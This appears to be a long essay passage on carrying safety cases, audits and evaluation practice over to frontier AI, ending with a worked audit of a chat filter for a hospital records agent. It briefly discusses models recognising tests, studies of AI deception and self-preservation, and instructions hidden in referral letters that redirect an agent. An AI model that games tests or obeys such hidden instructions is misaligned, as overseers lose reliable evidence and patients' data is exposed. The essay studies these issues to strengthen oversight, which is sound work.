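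The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to produce its safety case. The manufacturers did not involve anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, and they left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to very hot pipes. Officials accepted the document during a PowerPoint session.

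*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary, which blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was a proven-in-use argument made without regard for the conditions such an argument must meet. The fleet had got older, and the air force had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, so the record was less clean than people assumed.

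Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process instead of whether the argument was sound. Much the same complaints had come up several years earlier at the inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, having operators help write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety.

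### Did safety cases reduce harm?

One accident can't settle whether safety cases work. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed to reveal a fatal hazard and probably made people more complacent about it, but the aircraft might also have burned without a safety case. Defenders of the method say this safety case was done badly, but that explanation needs separate evidence, as it does with the surgical checklist.

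*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this claim had no source and that the published North Sea data did not support it. He quoted a 2003 study that found "good support" for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. However, the study reviewed literature on the perceived benefits of safety cases and did not compare accident rates.

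Wilkinson accepts that such a comparison would be difficult, because major accidents are rare. Suppose that an industry has one every ten years on average, and that safety cases would halve the rate. Over 20 years the industry would expect two accidents without safety cases and one with them. But even if safety cases did nothing, it would have a 41% chance of seeing no more than one:

e^(−2) × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

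A good 20 years would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases had worked, even if nothing else had changed.

Some of the most useful criticism of safety cases comes from the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the method's value "poor" and describe published success stories as little more than detailed anecdotes. They also point out that a company could have spent some of the money and effort that go into a safety case on other safety work. The method therefore has to be better than alternatives such as strict industry-specific rules, not just better than nothing.

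They want researchers to study how safety cases work, since this determines how to use them. Safety cases may work mainly by making engineers think harder about their own system. If so, a company that has software write the document will lose most of the benefit. This matters especially for AI labs, whose language models could draft a fluent safety case in minutes. If safety cases work mainly by helping outsiders find mistakes, automatic drafting may do less damage, but the company will need outsiders with the skill and authority to object. Wilkinson thinks a strong regulator is essential for this reason, and says that Leveson's critique overlooks it.

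### What the AI versions leave out

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how safety cases could apply to the most advanced AI models. They would treat a model as unsafe until its developer presents a convincing argument that it is safe. In their illustration, the developer has to show that the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and states how much the model could improve, through better tools or limited further training, before the safety case expires.

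No operating record could establish a rate that low, because the proven-in-use formula requires about 30 million years without such an event for 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore has to rest almost entirely on the argument and the tests of ability, so mistakes in the argument matter more than they would for a device with a long and relevant history.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, set out the reasoning behind such proposals. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, and those industries have techniques that would be useful for AI, so AI developers should use safety cases. The inference breaks down if the AI version drops the techniques. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI work does so in several ways:

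- **It starts too late.** Engineers traditionally begin a safety case before they build anything and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.
- **It defines hazards inconsistently.** One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Engineers already know that a system can pursue the wrong goal, and it is unclear whether that becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is large enough.
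- **It skips the argument.** In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient.

They also describe an idea that was borrowed incorrectly. An early AI paper suggested that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and an international report on AI safety repeated the suggestion. But risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases.

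This criticism is mostly that AI researchers haven't copied the method faithfully. It doesn't show that the method worked in the first place. A lab that followed all of Feakins and colleagues' recommendations would have a better safety case, but it would still be relying on a method that its own experts say is supported by poor evidence.

Practice may also be improving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations. One group of claims concerns severe misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims in most situations, that testing has not revealed. Anthropic concludes that this is "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the new ones, and its tests of their conduct.

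Combining several arguments makes sense, provided they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and that good results from earlier models and good results from the new one each divide those odds by four. If the two sets of results are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 6%. If both sets of models behaved well only because they recognised the tests, the second set of results adds nothing to the first, and the chance is at least 20%. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests without anyone noticing.

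The York group's own proposal for AI is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, in which Habli and colleagues make the safety case for a general-purpose model one part of a larger case. The other parts cover any AI trained for a specific purpose, the whole system in which the AI operates, and ethical trade-offs with values such as privacy and fairness. For example, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis should not needlessly suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. That clinical claim depends partly on the technical claim that developers penalised the model for such recommendations during training, so somebody has to check the two together.

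This structure makes sense for a hospital because it directs attention to the hospital's own patients and staff. But it also requires information that no single organisation has, since the hospital knows how its wards work and the AI company knows how it trained the model. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because they seem reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they are useful.

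### What engineers know about an autopilot

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the engineering that comes before the document. For an aircraft's autopilot, simplified, it goes as follows:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways sensors fail.
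2. State what the autopilot must do, such as hold the aircraft within a range of altitudes.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
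8. Assemble the argument that all of this is sufficient.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards, as with the 737 MAX and its single sensor. So aviation has good evidence for one part of its method, checking a system against a precise specification. This check requires such a specification and engineers who understand how the system works.

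General-purpose AI models lack both. Their developers don't know where customers will use them, which makes the first five steps difficult, and nobody understands a trained model well enough to do the sixth and seventh properly. Labs rely instead on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". When a test goes badly, labs usually adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

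They see two other ways AI assurance could go wrong. It may address the wrong risks, for example by considering only extreme misuse when a minor fault could do great harm across millions of users. It may also fail to tell the public and other users clearly why and under what conditions they should trust a system. The US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards depend on what the software controls.

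They propose working through all eight steps for a few representative uses and adding a separate component, called a guard, that is simple enough to check thoroughly. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. The company knows the agent's environment and can list the hazards. It can also install a guard that blocks any payment above a limit or to an unapproved account, and base most of its safety case on that guard. In this case, most of the method's support factors are present.

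A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can easily compare a payment with a list of approved accounts, but it may need knowledge of biology to recognise that an innocent-looking answer would help someone make a weapon. Guards, as a method borrowed from other industries, may therefore be weakest for the catastrophic risks that most AI safety cases are about.

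### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic loosely based part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use. These range from handling harmless microbes on an open bench to working with viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. Anthropic copied the idea of successive levels, with stronger precautions for greater danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined levels of ability and the precautions for each, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level.

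It is hard to say how much harm biosafety levels have prevented. The precautions make obvious physical sense, since a virus can't infect someone it doesn't reach. But the United States has no complete national count of laboratory infections, and researchers have not compared laboratories that use the levels with similar ones that don't. The levels also work only if people follow them. Researchers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the original epidemic had ended.

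Several of the support factors are missing in AI. A laboratory usually knows which organism it will handle and can choose the biosafety level in advance, whereas an AI company has to find out what its model can do. In its own review of the policy, summarised in *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic mentions continuing difficulty in determining when a model has crossed a threshold. Biosafety levels are designed to keep an organism inside a building, while AI companies sell the public access to their models. Government agencies write the biosafety guidance, but Anthropic wrote its own levels and can change them.

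Anthropic has since changed them a great deal. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The levels now appear in an appendix of notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic says a change in April strengthened outside checks by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request external review of the risk reports.

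Anthropic also credits the policy with speeding up its third-level safeguards and encouraging other labs to adopt similar frameworks. Having the safeguards sooner is a real benefit if they work. GovAI says such frameworks have also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Neither the earlier safeguards nor the wide use of these frameworks shows how much harm the levels prevented.

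Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. So the company will still hold models back. A voluntary pause may protect people as well as a promised one, but outsiders can't count on it in advance.

### Nuclear treaties and bank stress tests

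Many proposals for international control of AI also borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. A popular idea is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Several works point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules even over physical material. Software is easier to copy and harder to find than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

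Some researchers therefore favor controlling advanced computer chips, which are physical and come from only a few suppliers. This approach draws on the reason nuclear material controls can work, without copying the institution that runs them. But unlike nuclear material, chips don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect. And once someone publishes a trained model, others can use it without the computing power needed to train it.

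The review mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, and warn of mistakes. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, so a lab should not postpone safety research in the belief that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. The argument seems right for concepts and for widening the debate, but a warning predicts that something will fail again, and that prediction needs support factors too. The warning about spies carries over only if today's labs have rivals with similar skill and motivation, which they probably do.

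Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* compares eight fields with the help of outside experts. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and medical devices require strict tests before use. These tests offer strong assurance but are expensive and slow to change. They also rely on decades of regulatory experience and detailed technical standards, which AI does not yet have. Cybersecurity tests and bank stress tests are more flexible because the systems they examine interact with a changing world. Regulators in these two fields may use a test to learn about risks rather than to decide whether to punish anyone.

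Microsoft concludes that "no analogy perfectly fits" and finds genome editing and nanoscience especially instructive, because their risks become clear only in a particular use. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in flexible rules, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe themselves as outsiders to AI development, also emphasise particular uses. Microsoft's comparison explains how each field designed its tests but does not measure how much harm the tests prevented, so it can suggest methods for AI without showing which is best.

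### Starting before there is evidence

People who favour borrowing don't usually claim that the evidence is complete. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for safety cases, but argue that writing a structured argument exposes hidden assumptions and lets other people find mistakes. A shared format also lets developers, regulators and outside reviewers disagree about a particular claim instead of about whether a model is "safe". Even the York researchers who call the evidence poor think there are good reasons to expect safety cases to help, and they compare the question to whether people should have worn masks early in the Covid pandemic.

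The argument for trying safety cases is strong. AI companies are releasing models now, and somebody has to decide whether each release is acceptable. Waiting for a trial would not avoid that decision. Writing down the argument for it also makes the argument easier to criticise.

But it doesn't justify calling safety cases proven. If they are only a sensible starting point, a lab should use them in addition to its other precautions and look for signs that they are failing. A lab that considers them proven might cut its testing budget or release a riskier model because the document looks convincing. The Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case but lacked fire suppression where it needed it. Governments should also be careful about writing a borrowed method into law too early, since Microsoft's experts warn that early choices about testing are difficult to reverse.

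AI researchers could collect better evidence than the nuclear industry did, and without waiting for accidents. They could plant known faults in a set of AI systems and randomly assign reviewers to receive the same test results as either a safety case or an ordinary technical report. Safety cases would have shown some value for review if the reviewers who received them found more of the faults, and would have done harm if those reviewers found no more but felt more confident. The experiment would not show whether writing a safety case leads engineers to build a safer model. To test that, a lab could randomly assign some teams to start a safety case before training their models, and later compare how many serious faults outside testers find in each team's work.

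## How should an auditor treat a claim that something was proven elsewhere?

Anyone who reviews a safety case has to decide how much to rely on other people's checks. Financial auditors routinely make the same decision. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor needs to know that the payroll figures are right. But a payroll firm with a thousand clients can't let every client's auditor inspect it, so it hires one auditor to write a report that all of them can use.

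International Standard on Auditing 402 sets conditions for relying on another auditor's report. The client's auditor has to check that the other auditor is competent and independent, that the report covers the right period, and that the tests it describes are relevant to the client's accounts. The client's auditor stays fully responsible for the opinion on those accounts, even if somebody else checked the payroll.

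Software companies often give customers a SOC 2 report on their security. A Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Either type covers only the systems that the company chose to include, and may leave out subcontractors, such as the developer of the language model behind a product. The report also lists what customers must do for the controls to work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. These conditions are support factors, and an auditor who relies on the report has to check that the customer meets them.

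A clean SOC 2 report is good evidence that a filter vendor has working controls over its customers' data, but not that the filter catches harmful requests, because the audit didn't test that.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, leaves a similar gap. The organisation needs policies, clear responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting problems, and it chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover. The standard sets no maximum error rate. Two vendors could hold the same certificate when one's filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the other's misses 20%, and either could replace its model every month without losing the certificate. The certificate is still of some use as evidence about the organisation, though not about the model. A certified vendor is probably more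 likely to know which version a customer is running and to have somebody who deals with reports of harm.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the argument someone might make from a certificate: the system follows a certain framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks, so the system's risks are acceptable. An auditor can confirm the first premise from the certificate. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which a standard that sets no limit on errors can't establish.

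Measure 2.5 of the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls on organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed it. The framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a test, but a vendor that follows it should be able to give an auditor a page on where its results may not hold. If the vendor can't list any limits, it probably hasn't looked for them.

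### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts audit the companies that build the most advanced models, using non-public information to verify the companies' safety and security claims. They point out that public information rarely shows whether a test's conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some interest in seeing demand for audits grow.

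The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavier reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
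| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | As above, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Access would grow with the level and scope of the audit. Auditors could see the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions, and they could interview staff. For the most sensitive material, the company could let a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

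An auditor at the lowest level might accept a developer's statement that the model it tested is the model it released, whereas an auditor at a higher level would compare the two. If an audit report doesn't separate what the auditor checked from what the developer supplied, a reader may treat the developer's claims as audited.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose the measures themselves instead of confirming the company's choices, and want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. They think a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour.

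Even an audit at the highest level would mainly establish facts about the developer. A hospital that bought the developer's model would know that the source evidence was honest and complete, which is more than most buyers know now. It would still have to find out whether the results held on its own wards.

### METR inside Anthropic

The deepest outside access so far began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" inside the company. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

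Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's staff get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

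These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October but arranged before the new terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the company's report can judge its reasoning but can't find out what it left out.

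On 5 November, METR published its first results under deeper access, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how access made a difference. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

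METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded about those models. But to apply the conclusion to Anthropic's next model, or to another company, they would need to know which facts it depended on, and some of those are not public.

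When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, part of Anthropic's case was that its newer models were continuous with earlier ones. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much more computing power went into each model, so Anthropic told METR. According to METR, Anthropic also provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, which other auditors could also do.

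Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some lab staff also work. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges wrote a month before the terms became public, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. The rest stands, because Anthropic can still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

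Some evidence points the other way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has also refused to endorse a finding, which matters because an auditor's approval is informative only if the auditor sometimes withholds it. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

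According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028.

### "Proven for System Z"

Auditors of AI systems will often meet arguments by analogy. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and list analogy among the recognised kinds of reasoning. Their example is "safety controls proven for System Z apply to System X with minor adaptation". They think analogy helps developers assemble a first safety case for a new system before much test data exists, but warn that it gets weaker as the two systems' designs or surroundings diverge.

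For example, a developer might infer that a new AI tool for helping doctors with diagnosis is safe because it has the same model architecture and data checks as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed.

An auditor should be slow to accept this claim. A new interface can change what doctors type, which warnings they notice and how readily they accept a suggestion. Bean and colleagues found that the models did well alone, but members of the public using them didn't. The two years of safe use count for little unless somebody would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

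The argument would be much stronger if the developer showed that doctors make the same decisions with both interfaces. The developer could give 50 doctors the same 40 cases, half with each interface, and compare the decisions. That would take a few weeks and would test the one thing the developer admits has changed.

Lee and colleagues found a related weakness in many published safety cases, which argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. An auditor has to trace such an argument back to a system that somebody tested directly, as researchers traced the metal hip implant back through its predecessors. At most a tenth of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed linked their claims to monitoring after release, so an analogy that was no longer true could easily stay in the safety case.

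### Grading evidence on external validity

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published a rubric that an auditor could adapt. They wanted to know how well the evidence supports the fear that developers might lose control of AI agents. They took 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself, and rated each study on construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers the whole of a property) and external validity. For external validity, the raters considered:

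- whether the models, tasks or conditions were narrow or unrepresentative;
- whether the test differed from real use in ways that matter;
- whether the researchers used suitable methods to bring out the ability in question;
- whether their choices, such as the wording of prompts, could have produced the result;
- whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a test.

Three of the authors separately rated each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all. On external validity, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient".

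The dangers may still be real. Uuk and colleagues stress that artificial tests could also understate a risk, and that for the most dangerous abilities a realistic experiment might be too dangerous to run. They also had to make many judgement calls. When they checked how stricter and more generous raters might have scored the studies, the verdict on whether models are aware of their situation ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

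Before using the rubric for transferred claims, an auditor should change the rule that gives a study the strongest verdict if most of its scores are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient". The rubric sensibly rates a study "speculative" if any score is "insufficient", but a merely cautious score can be outweighed by the others. One study got the strongest verdict despite a cautious score on external validity. It found that models up to mid-2025 largely lacked situational awareness, and developers have since reported models that recognise tests much more often. A claim about a new setting depends on external validity, so good scores elsewhere shouldn't make up for a weak one there. The European Chemicals Agency's rule, which requires every element to reach the minimum, is safer.

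### The shop's filter, assessed for the hospital

The vendor of the retail chat filter now offers it to the hospital as "proven to stop more than 98% of harmful requests". The hospital wants it for an agent that can search patient records, read referral letters and send messages, so it hires an auditor. As before, the numbers are invented.

**Restating the claim.** The vendor's sentence has no version, place or period, and it lumps all harmful requests together. The auditor rewrites it as something that could turn out false:

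> Over the next 12 months, version 4.1 of the filter, on its default settings, will miss fewer than 10% of each type of harmful request to the hospital's records agent and block fewer than 1% of legitimate staff questions.

The hospital chooses the two limits. It can tolerate 10% because it has other protections, such as logs of who opened which record. It limits wrongly blocked questions because a doctor who can't get an answer about an overdose may lose time the patient needs. The auditor then shows the vendor the new sentence. If the vendor won't commit to it, everyone finds that out before paying for a test.

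To check the source evidence, the auditor asks who wrote the 1,000 test requests, who marked the results, which version they tested and whether the vendor ran other tests that it hasn't mentioned. Buyers can seldom get these answers from published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. And 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

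Even a low error rate in the vendor's marking could hide many misses. The vendor marked about 985 of the 1,000 requests as blocked. If the auditor re-marks 100 of these and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. That would mean about 29 more misses and a true miss rate of about 4.5% instead of 1.55%. With so few records, the auditor may as well re-mark them all.

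**Listing the differences.** The auditor goes through the two settings with a nurse, a pharmacist and someone from the hospital's IT department.

| | Shop | Hospital | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Customers | Staff, and outsiders who write referral letters | Instructions hidden in a letter |
| What the model can do | Reply | Open records and send messages | A miss can expose a patient's data |
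| Ordinary questions | Sofas and deliveries | Doses, overdoses and self-harm | The filter blocks real work, or learns to let dangerous questions through |
| Length of a task | A few messages | Many steps | Harmless-looking steps add up to harm |
| Who is trying to misuse it | Mostly bored customers | Possibly criminals who want medical data | More persistent and skilful attempts |

To catch a harmful request, the filter needs two support factors. It has to receive the whole request at once, and the harm has to be visible in the words. The auditor finds that the hospital's software would pass each message to the filter separately, so the filter could not connect the steps of a longer request. The second factor can also be missing, because a nurse who asks for a neighbour's test results out of curiosity may use the same sentence as a nurse who is treating the neighbour. No filter that reads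 only text can tell them apart, however well it worked in the shop. The hospital needs its records system to check who may open which record, a simple guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

Staff also have to keep using the filter. In the shop, a wrongly blocked customer might buy a sofa elsewhere, but a doctor frustrated by wrong blocks might paste a patient's details into a public chatbot. The auditor can't measure this in advance, so they list it for monitoring.

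**Testing the differences that matter.** The auditor accepts the vendor's result for blunt requests once the re-marking is done, because nothing on the list should make these harder to recognise in a hospital. Everything else needs to be tested there. Security testers and clinicians write the harmful requests together, without showing them to the vendor, and the hospital supplies real staff questions with patients' details removed. Pharmacy questions form a separate group from the start because the auditor already suspects they will cause trouble.

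The auditor also sets the pass marks in advance. The filter may miss at most 12 of 200 requests, because a filter with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. By the same reasoning, it may block at most three of 800 legitimate questions.

| Test | Items | Errors allowed | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 200 | 12 | 11 | Pass |
| Multi-step requests | 200 | 12 | 44 | Fail |
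| Instructions hidden in letters | 200 | 12 | 70 | Fail |
| Legitimate questions, wards and clinics | 800 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Legitimate questions, pharmacy | 800 | 3 | 84 | Fail |

The pass marks are strict enough that a filter with a true miss rate of 5% on disguised requests, well within the limit, would still fail the first test about one time in five. The vendor could reasonably ask for a larger test, which would make such a failure less likely. The vendor shouldn't get a second test of the same size just because the filter failed the first, since a filter that is retested enough times will eventually pass.

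The auditor could approve the filter only for typed requests from wards and clinics. The pharmacy would not use it, and the agent would not read referral letters or send messages. Multi-step requests are harder to exclude because users don't identify them as such. The hospital could restrict each session to a single patient's record that the member of staff is already entitled to open. This would limit what a multi-step request could achieve, though it wouldn't help the filter recognise one. The auditor would try to get around the restriction before relying on it.

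Some of the failures may be easy to fix. If the hospital's software sent the whole conversation to the filter, the filter might catch many more multi-step requests. The hospital would then need to repeat the multi-step test and the tests the filter had passed, because a filter that sees more text might block more legitimate questions.

Some events should end the approval without discussion, including a new version of the filter or of the agent's language model, a new tool for the agent, and use by a new department. The approval also ends after 12 months, or as soon as the hospital confirms that a request that got past the filter has exposed a patient's record.

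Gradual decline is harder to notice. To detect it, the hospital could send the filter 200 fresh disguised requests each month, mixed in with ordinary traffic but with no effect on real records. If the hospital suspended the filter at 20 misses, a filter that still missed 5.5% would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 100. If the miss rate rose to 15%, the alarm would sound in the first month about 98% of the time. The original test's limit of 12 misses would be too strict for this purpose, because a filter that still missed 5.5% would exceed it in about three months out of ten, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

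These planted requests can't reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Somebody also has to read a random sample of the conversations the filter let through, and ask staff whether they have started working around the filter.

### Wording the finding

Financial auditors state their conclusions in one of four standard forms. They give an unqualified opinion if they accept the accounts, and a qualified opinion if they accept them except for a stated problem. They give an adverse opinion if the accounts are badly wrong, and a disclaimer if they couldn't get enough evidence to decide. People often confuse the last two. A hospital would refuse the filter whether it was shown to be unsafe or just not shown to be safe, but more evidence might help only in the second case.

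If the filter had passed every test, the auditor could write an unqualified finding:

> In the auditor's opinion, version 4.1 of the filter misses fewer than 10% of each listed type of harmful request to the hospital's records agent and blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate staff questions. The auditor regraded the vendor's results for blunt requests and tested the other types at the hospital in November 2026. This opinion expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if any of the listed conditions changes.

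The actual results support only a limited one:

> In the auditor's opinion, the filter meets the stated limits for blunt and disguised requests typed by ward and clinic staff, but not for multi-step requests, instructions hidden in referral letters or questions from the pharmacy. The hospital should use it only with the listed restrictions, which reduce the harm from multi-step requests but do not prevent them. The vendor's tests in retail chat do not support any wider use in the hospital.

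METR's November review has roughly this form, since it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but not its treatment of the early warning threshold.

If the vendor had withheld its records and refused to allow a test at the hospital, the auditor would have to refuse:

> The auditor cannot give an opinion on whether the filter is safe for the hospital's records agent, because the vendor supplied a single overall figure from retail chat, did not provide the underlying results and did not permit a test at the hospital. The auditor has not found that the filter is unsafe. The auditor could give an opinion after a test on the five groups of requests and questions in the annex.

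The last sentence is useful because it shows the vendor what to do next. In its refusal in May, METR also gave specific reasons that Anthropic could act on. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the company's framing of the survey and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research.

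The vendor will want to tell other hospitals that an independent auditor has approved its filter. If it leaves out the exceptions to a limited finding, that claim could mislead them as much as the original "proven" did. The auditor's contract should therefore require the vendor to quote the finding in full or not at all. Another hospital's auditor could then use the report much as a client's auditor uses the payroll firm's report. If the second hospital has the same version, the same restrictions and similar staff, it may need only a small test of its own. If the hospital wants the agent to read referral letters, its auditor can cite the report as a reason to refuse.
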